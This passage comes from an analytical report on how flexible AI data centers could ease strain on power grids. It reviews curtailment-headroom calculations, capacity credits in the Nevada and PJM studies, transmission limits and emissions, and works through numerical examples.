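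The true figure could be lower than the technical potential. More people and programs are using finished models, which will probably raise inference's share of AI computing. If training's share of capacity fell from 13% to 8%, Ember's 3% would fall to about 1.8%. Operators may also decline to offer what they could technically provide. Mytton predicted in *If only data centers would participate in demand response* that data centers were "unlikely to adopt it in any meaningful way." Google's cautious comments to MISO also suggest a lower figure, as does the lack of waiting jobs that Li found in the Alibaba fleet.

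Google's contracts provide a rough check on the participation assumption. REA cites an International Energy Agency projection that data centers will use up to 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, which is an average draw of about 108 GW. Ember's 3% is 3.2 GW of that average draw, or about twice as much if it is measured against capacity and sites draw half their rated power on average. Google has promised a gigawatt, part of it at a site not yet built, which is between a sixth and a third of what Ember expects from the whole world in 2030. This suggests that 3% is somewhat low, at least for companies that control their own chips and have plenty of work that can wait, though a promise is weaker evidence than a delivered cut.

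For a new site built for training, a cut of 20% to 25% for a few hours is a better starting point than Ember's average. Ember's average may be roughly right for a site built to serve chatbots and coding assistants, but no one has yet measured how much of that work can wait. A utility would need to know which kind of site it is connecting, and whether the owner is likely to switch it from training to inference a few years into the contract.

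### On-site resources offer more, depending on what companies build

Ember found that switching to on-site power would relieve the grid much more than moving work. In the Texas example, the two sites could cut their grid demand during a critical event by up to 2.7 GW by running on their own generation, compared with 0.55 GW by moving work. EcoPortal puts these reductions at about 2% and 0.4% of the Texas grid operator's projected 2030 peak, which implies a peak of roughly 135 GW.

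Ember's widely repeated statement that on-site generation offers almost five times as much relief as cutting computing matches the ratio between these two figures. Applying that ratio elsewhere would be risky, because both sites are enormous and in a state where developers are building a lot of their own generation. At a site with no generators or batteries, the ratio is zero. At a training site that can cut its computing by 40% and has on-site power for its full load, it is 2.5.

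On-site power lets computing continue, so it is especially useful for the 87% of capacity that Ember expects to be hard to shift. According to the slides from the Asia Clean Energy Forum, existing backup generators mostly burn fossil fuels, and operators fear that using them to support the grid will make their own sites less reliable. An uninterruptible power supply (UPS) can respond quickly, but it must be built with a suitable battery system or retrofitted with one.

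Ember attaches a condition to its finding. The benefit to the power system depends on what developers build and how governments regulate it.

How long the Abilene site could cut its grid use depends on what its developers build. According to Grid Status' *Hype or Hyperscale*, the site has gas generation, and in May 2025 the developer Lancium showed a map with a 1,000 MW battery storing 4,000 MWh, although details of the plan were hard to find. Such a battery could run at full output through a four-hour summer evening peak but not through a two-day cold spell. Gas generators could run for the whole cold spell if their gas supply didn't fail.

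Developers' US plans included roughly 56 GW of on-site capacity as of early 2026, or 30% of all planned data center construction, according to market data cited by pv magazine. More than 20.6 GW of that was in Texas. In October, Ember put announced on-site generation for Texas data centers at 40 GW, according to EcoPortal's *Ember señala que solo el 3 % de la capacidad* (2026). The counts may differ in what they include, and developers will probably cancel some of these projects.

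How much of this equipment can relieve the grid in an emergency depends on how many of the sites normally draw power from the grid. SemiAnalysis describes emerging arrangements in Texas that combine on-site generation with continued access to the grid. MIT CPC warns that when data centers have to supply their own generation and build it off-site, the power still has to travel over transmission and distribution lines, which adds to the strain on them.

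The emissions depend even more on how often the plants run. In November, BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) estimated that if companies build and operate every gas plant announced for US data center sites, the plants would add emissions equal to 10% of the US power sector's 2025 total. Power from these plants is dirtier than power from the grid in the same markets. BloombergNEF worries more that plants meant to run until a grid connection arrives will keep running afterward because they are already paid for. A generator that ran 80 hours a year would burn less than 1% of the fuel it would running all year, so a rule that limits hours would remove most of the emissions while keeping most of the relief to the grid.

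In Malaysia, the company DayOne has agreed to combine 1.5 GW of solar power with large batteries for its data centers, according to EcoPortal. Solar panels alone do little to meet an evening peak, so the relief to the grid would depend on how much energy the batteries hold at sunset.

Ember concludes that load shifting and on-site generation work best together, and a calculation for the 1,000 MW data center supports this. A 1,000 MWh battery could cut the site's grid draw by 250 MW for four hours. If the operator also slowed enough training to save 100 MW, the battery would have to supply only 150 MW and would last 6 hours and 40 minutes. The site's chatbots would run at full speed throughout.

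## Calculations of spare room on the existing grid

Sivaram's claim at the launch that moderately flexible data centers could add 100 GW to the existing American grid goes back to a calculation that Duke University researchers published in February 2025. In *Rethinking Load Growth*, Norris, Profeta and colleagues (2025) estimated how much constant new demand the country's power systems could serve without exceeding their past peaks, if the new customers cut their grid draw whenever total demand would otherwise go higher. They called this amount "curtailment-enabled headroom" and calculated it to be 98 GW at a curtailment rate of 0.5%.

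Tyler Norris, the study's lead author, was then a doctoral student and has since taken an energy policy job at Google, according to Latitude Media. He was among the coalition leaders who spoke to reporters for the launch. Harder gives his title as head of advanced energy market innovation and names him as the source for Google's 1 GW of reducible demand. AEMA members who cite the study today are therefore citing a colleague's work, but this matters less than it does for the field trials because anyone can repeat the study's simple arithmetic using public data.

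### How the researchers measured headroom

The study covers 22 of the largest balancing authorities, the organizations that match supply and demand in their own areas. Some are regional grid operators such as PJM and MISO, and others are single utilities. Together they serve about 95% of the country's peak demand. For each one, Norris and colleagues took hourly demand from 2016 through 2024, filled gaps, and corrected obvious errors.

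They used the highest demand each area had already met as a stand-in for capacity, rather than counting power plants, reasoning that utilities had prepared for at least that much. "Our system is prepared to serve that highest peak," co-author Dalia Patino-Echeverri explained in WUNC's *Study suggests utilities may be overbuilding and overspending* (2025). Each area has two ceilings, its highest hourly demand in summer and in winter over the nine years. The summer ceiling also applies in April, May, September and October, and the winter ceiling in November and March.

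For a new load of L gigawatts, the cut needed in hour t is

C(t) = max(0, D(t) + L − P(t))

where D(t) is the existing demand in that hour and P(t) is the ceiling for the season. If existing demand plus the new load stays under the ceiling, the cut is zero. Adding up the cuts over a year gives the energy the new customers give up, and the curtailment rate is

r(L) = (sum of C(t) over the year) ÷ (L × 8,760)

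averaged over the nine years. The headroom is the largest L for which r(L) stays within a chosen limit. A computer program finds it by trying different values of L.

Nationally, the headroom was 76 GW at a curtailment limit of 0.25%, 98 GW at 0.5%, 126 GW at 1% and 215 GW at 5%. Each further gigawatt requires more cuts than the one before. The step from 76 to 98 GW doubles the curtailment rate for everyone, and the extra energy lost equals about 1.4% of what the added 22 GW could use in a year. For the step from 126 to 215 GW, the extra energy lost is almost 11% of what the added 89 GW could use. If all the data centers share the cuts equally, those that connect early will have to cut more as others arrive.

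Headroom also depends on how uneven an area's demand is. Average demand across the 22 areas was 53% of peak demand. This share was lowest at Arizona Public Service and Salt River Project, the two utilities in the Phoenix trial. Their customers use air conditioning heavily on summer afternoons and much less power for the rest of the year, which leaves more room for a constant new load. At the 5% limit, differences in seasonal use explained 86% of the variation between areas in headroom relative to their size. At the 0.5% limit they explained only 48%, probably because the result then depends on a few extreme hours.

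### A small example

Suppose a region's demand is 100 GW for 10 hours of the year, 95 GW for 40 hours and at most 90 GW for the rest. Its ceiling is therefore 100 GW. A group of data centers wants to add a constant 10 GW.

| Existing demand | Hours | Room under the ceiling | Cut needed | Energy cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 GW | 10 | 0 GW | 10 GW | 100 GWh |
| 95 GW | 40 | 5 GW | 5 GW | 200 GWh |
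| 90 GW or less | 8,710 | At least 10 GW | 0 GW | 0 GWh |

The data centers cut their use by 300 GWh. At full power all year they would have used 87,600 GWh, so the curtailment rate is 0.34%. If the curtailment limit were 0.25%, the region could take only about 7.1 GW of data centers. At 0.5% it could take more than 10 GW, but how much more depends on the number of hours when existing demand is just below 90 GW.

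### Why a cut of 0.34% can require a shutdown

The 0.34% is a share of the year's energy, and the cuts in power at peak hours are much larger. A 1,000 MW site among these data centers would have to draw nothing from the grid in the 10 peak hours and at most 500 MW in another 40. Over the year it would give up the equivalent of 30 hours at full load. That is a small loss for its owner, but the utility has to meet demand in every one of the 10 peak hours.

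If the site can cut its draw by only 25%, it still takes 750 MW at the peak, when existing customers are already using all 100 GW of capacity, so the region needs another 750 MW. If all 10 GW of data centers have the same limit, the region's peak rises to 107.5 GW.

This result holds for any numbers. In the hour when existing demand reaches its ceiling, D(t) equals P(t), so the formula gives a cut equal to L, the entire new load. Under the study's rule, the grid therefore has no headroom for customers that can never cut more than 25%. Even a 1 MW site would still draw 0.75 MW in that hour, which would push the total above the ceiling.

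An operator that can cut its power use by only 25% through slower computing needs batteries or generators for the rest, or has to shut down. In the example, the 1,000 MW site would need 750 MW of on-site power in the 10 peak hours and 250 MW in the 40 hours at 95 GW. The curtailment rate is 0.34% however these hours are spread out, but the battery storage needed depends on how many are consecutive. If the peak hours come two at a time on five afternoons, 1,500 MWh would cover each pair, as long as the battery can recharge between them. If all 10 come in a row during a cold spell, the site needs 7,500 MWh.

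Norris and colleagues, like AEMA, accept on-site power as a way to cut grid draw, so their headroom figures don't measure how much computing data centers would slow.

### How deep and how long the study's cuts are

The study reports the number of hours with cuts in which at least a given share of the new load could keep running. Subtracting that number from the total hours with cuts gives the number of hours with deeper cuts. All figures are averages across the 22 areas.

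| Curtailment rate | Headroom | Hours a year with any cut | Hours with a cut above 25% | Hours with a cut above 50% | Average length of a cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 85 | 35 | 12 | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 177 | 71 | 22 | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126 GW | 366 | 142 | 43 | 2.5 hours |
| 5% | 215 GW | 1,848 | 721 | 204 | 4.5 hours |

At every rate, the average cut is about a quarter of the new load, the same depth as in the Phoenix trial. But at 98 GW, a data center that could cut only 25% would fall short in 71 of the 177 hours, or 40%. In 22 hours it would have to cut by more than half, which is deeper than any cut in the published trials. Norris and colleagues don't break those 22 hours down further, but their formula requires a 100% cut in each area's record hour.

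In most years the data centers would cut less than that, because the ceiling is the highest demand in nine years and demand in a mild summer stays well below it. The average rate is therefore a poor guide to a bad year, which is what planners build for. Suppose the 50 tight hours in the example occur in only one year out of nine, and demand never goes above 90 GW in the others. The average curtailment rate for the same 10 GW drops from 0.34% to 0.04%, but the data centers still have to leave the grid for 10 hours in the bad year.

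The averaging also overstates current headroom where demand grew between 2016 and 2024. The early years include spare room that newer customers have since taken up, which lowers the average rate.

Data centers seem able to handle cuts of average length, since batteries often store four hours of output and the Phoenix cluster held its cut for three hours. But the average doesn't show how long the worst cut lasted. A region with 40 one-hour cuts and one 40-hour cut would have an average of just under two hours. The average also counts every hour with any cut, including hours in which the new load had to give up only 1% of its power.

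At the 0.5% rate, 177 hours of cuts a year, averaging 2.1 hours each, amount to roughly 84 separate events. Norris and colleagues chose their limits with existing demand-response programs in mind and describe the number of hours as comparable. They mention programs at two large Californian utilities that cap interruptions at 180 hours a year or 10 events a month. The 177 hours are just under the annual cap, while the 366 hours at the 1% rate are about twice the cap. If most of the 84 events fell within four months, there would be about 20 a month, twice the monthly cap. The hours are therefore comparable at the two lower rates, but a data center would probably have to respond more often than those programs allow.

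### Lines, reserves and the tightest hours

The most important omission is the network, as Norris and colleagues acknowledge. They added up demand across each balancing authority as if every power plant could supply every customer. Checking whether a new data center would overload nearby lines or the local substation requires a power-flow simulation, which they leave to future work.

This matters because data centers cluster. The 98 GW is the sum of 22 figures, ranging from 17.8 GW in PJM to 0.6 GW at Dominion Energy South Carolina. In PJM, I&M had received requests for 4.4 GW from what the study calls a "handful" of data centers, enough to increase the utility's peak by 157%. Those data centers would use about a quarter of PJM's headroom, and all of their power would have to come through one utility's network. In Texas, the two sites that Ember examined would use more than half of the grid's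 10 GW of headroom at the 0.5% rate.

The study also assumes that the grid is closest to a shortage when demand is highest. This assumption has become less reliable on grids with a lot of solar power. Suppose demand is 100 GW at 5 p.m., when solar panels supply 15 GW, and 93 GW at 8 p.m., when they supply none. Other plants have to supply 85 GW at 5 p.m. and 93 GW at 8 p.m. The headroom formula would show 7 GW of spare room at 8 p.m., even though the grid is closer to a shortage then than at 5 p.m. Norris and colleagues acknowledge that shortages are shifting away from the hours of peak demand as renewable generation grows.

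The study's rule may also overstate the spare room in spring and autumn. It assumes the grid can serve as much demand in April as at the summer peak, but utilities tend to shut plants down for maintenance in the mild months. Data centers that run at full power through April would leave less room for that work. The formula also assumes that plants can start up and change their output as fast as needed, and that the new load responds at once. If the load responds slowly, the grid operator needs other reserves to fill the gap. If it drops very fast, it can disturb the voltage where the local network is weak.

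Other simplifications make the estimate too low. For example, the study leaves out the plants that utilities keep in reserve. If the region in the example has 115 GW of plants, it could physically serve the 107.5 GW that remains when all the data centers cut by 25%. Its reserve would then shrink from 15% to about 7%, leaving less backup if plants break down in the same hours. So some of the 7.5 GW might not require new plants, but the risk of shortages would be higher. Estimating how much of the reserve a utility can safely give up requires models that include plant failures.

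Assuming constant demand also exaggerates the cuts. A site with 1,000 MW of capacity that usually draws 800 MW adds only 800 MW to the peak, so it has less to cut. The study may also overstate the cuts needed in California, where 92% of them fall in winter. Demand there is highest in summer, so the state has plants that winter demand doesn't need. But the study keeps winter demand below the winter record, which requires cuts when some of those plants may be available. Its estimate of 5 GW of headroom in California at the 0.5% rate may therefore be too low.

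Adding up these errors requires a more detailed model. Chen and Zheng (2026), whose model in *To Defer or To Shift* includes limits on transmission lines, call the Duke study's treatment coarse-grained. Norris and colleagues anticipated this criticism in the Duke study. They describe their result as a "first-order" estimate of potential that "cannot be taken as an accurate estimate" of the load the system can accept, but they write that it points to a "vast potential that, even if overstated, warrants further research." This is a fair defense of the study, but it doesn't justify using the 98 GW figure as a forecast. In February 2026, the Duke center that published the study, the Nicholas Institute (2026), followed it with a model that includes investment in plants and reserve requirements.

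### From 98 GW to a slogan

On the day the study came out, Utility Dive reported a range of 76 to 126 GW. The Nicholas Institute wrote in its summary that "nearly 100 GW" could join the grid "with minimal impact." The same day, Sivaram, who was then also a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, published an essay about the study there, *America May Not Need a Massive Energy Build-Out*. He wrote that roughly 100 GW could connect in the near term with no new power supply and no upgrades to the wires that deliver it.

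His description of the cuts, 25% for two hours at a time and for fewer than 200 hours a year, was accurate as an average, but his statement about the wires contradicts the study. Norris and colleagues warn against reading their results to mean that the new load could connect "without any expansions in network capacity." They also reject the idea that the United States can meet its growing demand without new plants. They cite a forecast that the national winter peak will rise by 149 GW, from 694 GW in 2024 to 843 GW in 2034, which is more than the 126 GW of headroom at a 1% curtailment rate.

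Later accounts of the study often confused energy with power. According to RTO Insider, the existing system could handle much of the expected growth if AI data centers cut their energy use "by as little as 1% during times of peak demand." But if 126 GW of new data centers cut their power by only 1% at the peak, they would still add almost 125 GW to the old record. Energy Central's *How data centers can learn to turn off and help the grid* said that adding nearly 100 GW would require cuts for less than 44 hours a year, or 0.5% of all hours. That would be correct if every cut were a complete shutdown, but the study's figure is 177 hours, most of them with partial cuts. Volts, an energy newsletter and podcast, reported the energy share correctly.

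In March 2026, Fortune reported the 100 GW as a longer-term goal of Nvidia and Emerald AI's work, but Nvidia says on a page about Emerald AI's software that 100 GW on existing grids "could be harnessed immediately." Even if the estimate were exact, the capacity could not be used immediately, because developers still have to build the data centers, and each one needs a connection study and equipment that lets it leave the grid in the worst hours.

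On the day AEMA launched, 19 months after the study came out, Sivaram wrote that data centers needed to be "just moderately flexible during the grid's worst hours of the year" to unlock the 100 GW. The cuts are moderate in their average depth and in the energy lost over the year, but not in the worst hours, because the calculation requires the new load to leave the grid almost completely when demand is at its record.

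The study still shows support for a limited use of the existing grid. Demand comes close to its record in very few hours, so customers that can stop drawing power in those hours could use a great deal of energy from existing plants the rest of the time, wherever the lines can carry it. The researchers' claims for flexibility were more modest than the slogan. Three weeks after publication, Norris (2025) told a House committee that flexibility could be a "crucial bridge" that gives utilities time to plan and build resources that take longer.

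The slogan adds the assumption that a moderate cut is enough. If the 98 GW of new data centers could cut their power use by only 25%, they would still draw 73.5 GW when each area's demand was at its record. Utilities would have to supply that from their reserves or build more capacity.

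## Power-system models with plants, lines and long shortages

Unlike the headroom calculation, which compares demand with past records, power-system models include the plants and lines that supply the power. Some test whether a set of plants could meet demand through many combinations of weather and breakdowns, some calculate the flow on each line, and some choose which plants to build at the lowest cost. By September 2026, researchers had used all three kinds to study flexible data centers. Most found that flexibility reduced the need for new capacity, but by well under one megawatt for each megawatt of new data center.

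### How planners put a value on a cut

A grid can run short on a day of fairly ordinary demand. Suppose a region has 115 GW of plants, a record demand of 100 GW and a demand today of 92 GW. The headroom formula subtracts today's demand from the record and gives 8 GW of spare room. But if 15 GW of plants are down for maintenance and a cold snap freezes the gas supply to another 10 GW, only 90 GW is available and the region is 2 GW short.

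Planners use resource adequacy models to find combinations like this. *Resource Adequacy with Large Loads* (Schwartz and Stenclik, 2026), an April report for the Energy Systems Integration Group (ESIG), a nonprofit group of grid engineers, describes the method. The model simulates thousands of combinations of weather and plant failures and counts how often supply falls short. A common target is one day of shortage in ten years. Planners express the capacity needed to meet this target as a reserve margin above the expected peak. With a 15% margin, a data center that adds 100 MW to the peak requires 115 MW of capacity, counted after discounting each plant for its expected failures.

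Planners can use the same model to value a data center's cuts. They first adjust the plants until the region just meets its target with the data center always at full power. Then they let the data center cut in the tight hours, which makes shortages rarer, and add ordinary demand until shortages are as frequent as before. If 1,000 MW of possible cuts lets the region add 870 MW of ordinary demand, the cuts have a capacity credit of 87%.

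The credit depends on the limits the planners put into the model: how deep a cut can go, how long it can last, how often the utility can call for one, and how much energy the customer will give up in a year. It also depends on how likely the data center is to respond, which Schwartz and Stenclik call uncertain because such arrangements are new.

### Nevada: rare cuts, but deep ones

The most detailed published credits come from *Bringing Data Center Flexibility into Resource Adequacy Planning*, a 2025 study of NV Energy, Nevada's largest utility. The energy group GridLab produced it with Telos Energy, the consultancy where Schwartz and Stenclik work. St. John's *How data centers can move fast without breaking things* reports that both organizations had served as experts for groups that intervened in the regulatory case over NV Energy's 2024 resource plan. NV Energy expects data centers to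 grow from about 5% of its peak demand in 2025 to nearly 18% in 2030.

The study tested 1 GW and 2 GW of possible cuts, with three limits, expressed as uptime, on the energy that data centers would give up. At 99.5% uptime, for example, a data center gives up at most 0.5% of its yearly energy, equivalent to 44 hours at full load. A later slide presentation, PowerGEM's *Bringing Data Center Flexibility into Resource Adequacy Planning* (2026), gives the credits in the first two rows below, and the third row follows from them.

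| Possible cuts | 99.5% uptime (44 full-load hours) | 99.7% uptime (26 hours) | 99.9% uptime (9 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GW | 87% | 86% | 67% |
| 2 GW | 77% | 66% | 46% |
| Credit for the second gigawatt alone | 67% | 46% | 25% |

With 1 GW of cuts, raising the limit from 26 to 44 hours hardly changes the credit, so few of the simulated shortages can have required the extra hours. With 2 GW of cuts, the same increase in the limit raises the credit by 11 percentage points.

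The model seldom used all the hours of cuts it was allowed. The fleet of data centers cut power for an average of 3 to 42 hours a year, depending on the scenario. If the data centers took turns making their deepest cuts, each would cut for only 1 to 13 hours a year. These figures are averages over many simulated years, and a data center would have to cut for longer in a bad year. *Flexibility Up Front*, an earlier ESIG presentation (Stenclik and Schwartz, 2026), says that cuts for resource adequacy may come only a couple of times a year or less.

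The depth of the cuts is much harder to achieve. In this study, a gigawatt of flexibility means drawing a gigawatt less from the grid. NV Energy's new data centers would add about 2 GW to its peak by 2030, so the smaller case requires them to halve their grid use and the larger one requires them to stop using grid power completely. The deepest cut in the published trials was 40%. Ben Hertz-Shargel of the research firm Wood Mackenzie told St. John that it was too early for the industry to count on flexible computing, so much of the gigawatt would probably have to come from batteries and gas generators.

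With a 25% cut, the 1,000 MW data center from the earlier examples can reduce its demand by 250 MW. At a capacity credit of 87%, this replaces about 218 MW of capacity. If the site never cut its demand, it would need 1,150 MW of capacity, including a 15% reserve margin, so the utility would still have to provide about 930 MW.

The study found that with 1 GW of real cuts, NV Energy could put off 665 to 865 MW of new firm capacity and save $300 million to $400 million through 2050. PowerGEM itemizes the savings for one case, in which the utility builds fewer gas turbines and more solar power with batteries. The utility spends $586 million less on building and maintaining plants but $278 million more on running the system, for a net saving of $308 million.

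### PJM: when demand outruns new plants

Cuts are rare in the Nevada model because it builds enough capacity to meet its reliability target. PJM may not be able to build that fast. S&P Global (2026) projected in February that the region would be 15 GW short by 2030, because plants that can run on demand are retiring faster than dependable replacements arrive.

Muthiah and Parmar of the consultancy ICF estimate 80 hours of cuts in an average year in PJM, and bad years would bring more. For example, the average would still be 80 hours if four years out of five brought 40 hours of cuts and the fifth brought 240. An operator that signed up for 80 hours a year could then drain its batteries, reach the limits in its generator permits and lose its customers' patience in the year when cuts are most needed.

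*Flexible Data Centers* (Brancucci, Cutler and colleagues, December 2025), a study of PJM, found a lower figure of about 32 hours a year for shortages of generation. These hours fall into two or three events a year, mostly in extreme weather, and the longest lasts about 16 hours. The figure is probably lower partly because data centers in the study have to supply or pay for new capacity to cover the demand they can't cut. Few developers in PJM have had to do that so far. The software companies Camus and encoord worked on the study with a Princeton University laboratory. Google paid for the research and reviewed it before publication, and both software companies later joined AEMA.

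PJM forecast that it would need at least 5 GW of flexible demand by 2030 to avoid outages, according to Latitude Media's *PJM forecasts need for 5 GW of load flexibility by 2030*. Norris called that figure "fairly conservative." The forecast assumes that PJM connects 25% more new generation than it has in the past, and it leaves no reserve for plant failures.

PJM expects about 24 GW of new data centers between 2025 and 2030. If all of them could cut their power use by 25%, they would free 6 GW, enough to cover PJM's own estimate of the shortfall but less than half of S&P Global's estimate of 15 GW. To cover all 15 GW, every new data center would have to cut its use by more than 60%.

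### Why a cut in one place may not help a line elsewhere

Suppose a town at the end of a 1,000 MW power line draws 800 MW at its peak, and a developer wants to build a 500 MW data center there. At peak, the line would be 300 MW over its limit. Shutting down a different data center at the other end of the line would not reduce the load on it.

Most high-voltage networks have loops, so the effect of a power cut-back on an overloaded line depends on where it is made. Suppose plants at A serve customers at B and C, and three identical lines, each with a limit of 600 MW, connect the three places. Electricity divides among all the paths open to it, so two-thirds of B's power comes straight from A and one-third goes around through C. C's power divides in the same way. If B and C each draw 600 MW, the line from A to B carries 400 MW for B and 200 MW for C, which puts it at its limit. A new 150 MW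 data center at B overloads that line by 100 MW. Cutting demand at B by 150 MW would remove the overload, but at C it would take a 300 MW cut. Moving all the data center's work from B to C would remove only half the overload, because one-third of C's power travels through B.

Brancucci and colleagues ran this kind of calculation for a real network, using a PJM utility's own data. They added a 500 MW data center at each of six sites, one at a time. Two sites near the main high-voltage lines had no problem. The other four, under code names, did:

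| Site | Power available at all times | Deepest cut | Hours of cuts a year | Longest event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koala | 326 MW | 109 MW (25%) | 7 | 4 hours |
| Whale | 322 MW | 113 MW (26%) | 11 | 4 hours |
| Pony | 314 MW | 121 MW (28%) | 13 | 5 hours |
| Hare | 154 MW | 281 MW (65%) | 35 | 16 hours |

The percentages are shares of 435 MW, the modeled data center's peak draw. All six sites are within about 125 miles of one another, so a regional average would be of little use to a developer choosing between Koala and Hare.

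At Koala, slower computing could handle the line limits without batteries, but only with the full 25% cut, which would leave no margin for error. At Hare, it would fall far short, and the cheapest solution combined computing cuts with roughly 150 MW of four-hour batteries and about 50 MW of gas generators. The hours in the table are in addition to the 32 hours for generation, except where the two overlap. The study did not calculate the overlap.

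These results are the best evidence that a flexible connection can bring a data center online years earlier when a power line it depends on has no spare capacity. However, they cover only one utility, and the main results don't include cases where two data centers share the same lines.

### When flexibility leads to more construction

Chen and Zheng found that flexible data centers can increase the amount of generation worth building. Their April 2026 model chooses new plants for a grid with fixed lines and lets data centers delay work or move it to other sites. They ran it on two standard test networks, one with 14 connection points and a simplified western North American grid with 240.

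On the small network with ample line capacity, moving more work between sites steadily reduced spending on new plants, by up to 21%. With tighter lines, this spending fell in some cases and rose in others. In one case it rose by 7.1% even though total costs fell by 3.5%. The tight lines had kept some cheap power from reaching the data centers, so once the data centers could move work to where that power was, it paid to build more plants there.

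A fall in total cost is therefore poor evidence of a fall in required capacity, though flexibility doesn't necessarily make the grid less reliable or more expensive. Chen and Zheng's model also had no option to build new lines, which might have been cheaper.

In *Unlocking AI Data Center Interconnection Capacity* (October 2026), Fatima and Li modeled how large a data center could connect at one crowded point on a local distribution network, and compared how much the data center and its utility could each raise that limit. Without any flexibility, the limit was about 10.5 MW of computing equipment. Letting the data center delay work and use its backup batteries raised it by 2.1% to 5.4%, depending on the kind of work. Letting the utility use switches to move part of the load to other substations raised it by 42.5% to 45%. Doing both raised it by 45.9% to 50.8%, allowing a data center of up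 to 16 MW.

The data center's own contribution is small partly because the model covers a single day and every job has to run within it, so delaying jobs can flatten the site's demand but can't lower the day's total. The gains also varied greatly with location, and results from a network for 10 MW customers are a poor guide to a 1,000 MW campus on high-voltage lines. Still, the comparison raises the possibility, awkward for AEMA, that at some sites the utility may be able to free more capacity by reorganizing its own network than by asking the customer to cut.

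### Which plants get built, and what they emit

Models that include investment decisions can also show what replaces the plants a utility no longer needs. *Flexible Data Centers and the Grid* (Knittel, Senga and Wang, 2025), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), uses one to plan for 2030 in Texas, the Mid-Atlantic and the western grid. Together these regions have 82% of projected American data center demand. The study assumes that data centers can move at most 20% of their demand, by 1 to 24 hours, and that all postponed work still gets done.

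The study varies how much of that 20% moves, so its "60%" setting makes 12% of data center capacity flexible. The MIT Climate Policy Center's 2026 brief, which calls 60% flexibility over 12 hours modest, appears to use the same scale. If so, its 60% is also about 12% of capacity, much closer to the other estimates of movable work.

Costs fell in all three regions, by up to 5% in Texas. Flexible data centers competed mainly with batteries, since both move electricity use from expensive hours to cheap ones, so the model built fewer batteries. The Mid-Atlantic and the West also needed less gas capacity. In Texas, coal and nuclear plants retired, and gas plants ran more to fill in for wind.

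The effect on emissions depended on which plants were cheap to run in the hours to which data centers moved work. In Texas, where wind and solar supplied 54% of the electricity, flexibility cut carbon dioxide emissions by up to 40%, enough to bring them below the level with no data center growth. In the Mid-Atlantic and the West, emissions rose by as much as 3%. Renewables supplied only 22% of Mid-Atlantic electricity, and once data centers had used up the spare solar power, they moved work into hours when coal plants could generate more. This raised the average use of those coal plants from 50% to 59% of capacity.

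Knittel and colleagues tested this explanation by making renewables 30% more expensive in their Texas model. The renewable share dropped to 21%, coal plants stayed open and the emissions benefit disappeared. The result is convincing for data centers that shift work every day to save money. It applies much less to a data center that cuts its power use for 40 hours a year in emergencies, because those cuts would hardly change how often coal plants run.

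Agora Energiewende and Deloitte's *Value and enablers of data centre flexibility in Europe* (2026) finds that requiring data centers to be flexible for about 131 hours a year (1.5% of the time) would make 4 GW of gas and other thermal plants unnecessary by 2035 and save €500 million a year. If operators adjusted about 20% of their yearly load to suit the grid, the gains would be up to €1.7 billion a year, and renewables would replace 20 terawatt-hours of thermal generation.

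The 4 GW of plant that Europe would avoid is a modest share of the new demand, equal to about a fifth of data centers' average draw. The required cuts affect about 1 terawatt-hour, or 0.6% of data centers' yearly use, which implies an average draw of around 19 GW.

### Avoided, delayed or still to be built

Avoiding the need for a power plant saves far more than delaying it. If the cost of capital is 7% a year, never building a $1 billion plant saves the whole $1 billion, while building it three years later saves about $180 million.

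| Study | Region | Flexibility | Effect on capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GridLab and Telos | Nevada | 1 GW of cuts, 9 to 44 full-load hours a year at most | 665 to 865 MW of firm capacity put off |
| Muthiah and Parmar | PJM | About 80 hours of cuts in an average year | Buys time until new supply arrives |
| Brancucci and colleagues | PJM | 20% of new demand, about 32 hours a year | 273 MW avoided out of 2,170 MW for each new gigawatt |
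| Knittel and colleagues | Three US regions | Up to 20% of demand, moved by 1 to 24 hours | Fewer batteries; effect on gas plants varies |
| Agora Energiewende | Europe | About 131 hours a year | 4 GW of thermal plant avoided by 2035 |
| Chen and Zheng | Test networks | Work delayed or moved between sites | Spending on plants from 21% lower to 7% higher |
| Fatima and Li | One local network | Delayed work and backup batteries | Room for a 2% to 5% larger data center |

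Capacity is most clearly avoided when it would run only in the hours when supply is tightest. The 273 MW in PJM is mostly batteries and gas plants of this kind, and Europe's 4 GW probably is too. The Nevada result is harder to classify because ESIG's report describes the same megawatts as both deferred and avoided, and the model replaces some gas turbines with solar power and batteries.

The utility can avoid building a plant only while the data center keeps cutting its power use. If the data center's contract ends after ten years, or the owner switches from training to chatbots and stops offering cuts, the utility then has to build the plant it had delayed.

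For transmission lines, flexibility mostly lets a data center connect before upgrades are finished. Brancucci and colleagues assume that major upgrades take five to seven years and that a flexible data center can start after two, using its batteries and generators until the work is done. Schwartz and Stenclik give a similar example for generation, in which a data center accepts fewer than 500 hours of cuts to connect two years before the plants it needs are ready, but the utility still builds the same plants.

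Most of the capacity still has to be built even if data centers can cut their power use. In the PJM study, each gigawatt of new data centers leads to 2.17 GW of new plants and batteries. The total exceeds 1 GW because solar, wind and batteries count for less than their full output. If data centers let 20% of their demand be cut, the total falls to about 1.9 GW. Under the study's proposals, the data center would pay for most of this, which protects other customers' bills but doesn't reduce construction. At Koala, the cheapest plan includes about 200 MW of on-site gas generators to cover part of the demand that can't be cut.

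Whether a utility can avoid building capacity also depends on when it asks a data center to agree to cut its power use, and Stenclik told St. John that the request is being made at the wrong time. Once the utility has ordered a gas turbine, a later promise to cut saves very little. Timing also affects whether the operator will agree. Schwartz and Stenclik cite a Brattle Group estimate that AI computing is worth more than $10,000 per megawatt-hour, far above normal demand-response payments and several times the rental values worked out earlier for London and Manassas. An operator with a finished data center would refuse almost any ordinary offer, but one facing a five-year wait might accept 10 or 12 hours of cuts a year to connect in two years.

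### As more flexible data centers join

As more flexible data centers join a region, their cuts become longer as well as more frequent.

Take the region with a 20,000 MW peak, and suppose it wants to add 1,000 MW data centers without ever exceeding that peak. On its worst day, other demand averages 19,500 MW for two hours, 18,500 MW for three, 17,500 MW for four, 16,000 MW for eleven and 14,000 MW for the last four. If the data centers share the cuts equally, each has to do the following:

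| Data centers | Hours with cuts that day | Energy each gives up or supplies itself |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1,000 MWh |
| 2 | 5 | 2,250 MWh |
| 3 | 9 | 3,830 MWh |
| 5 | 20 | 8,100 MWh |

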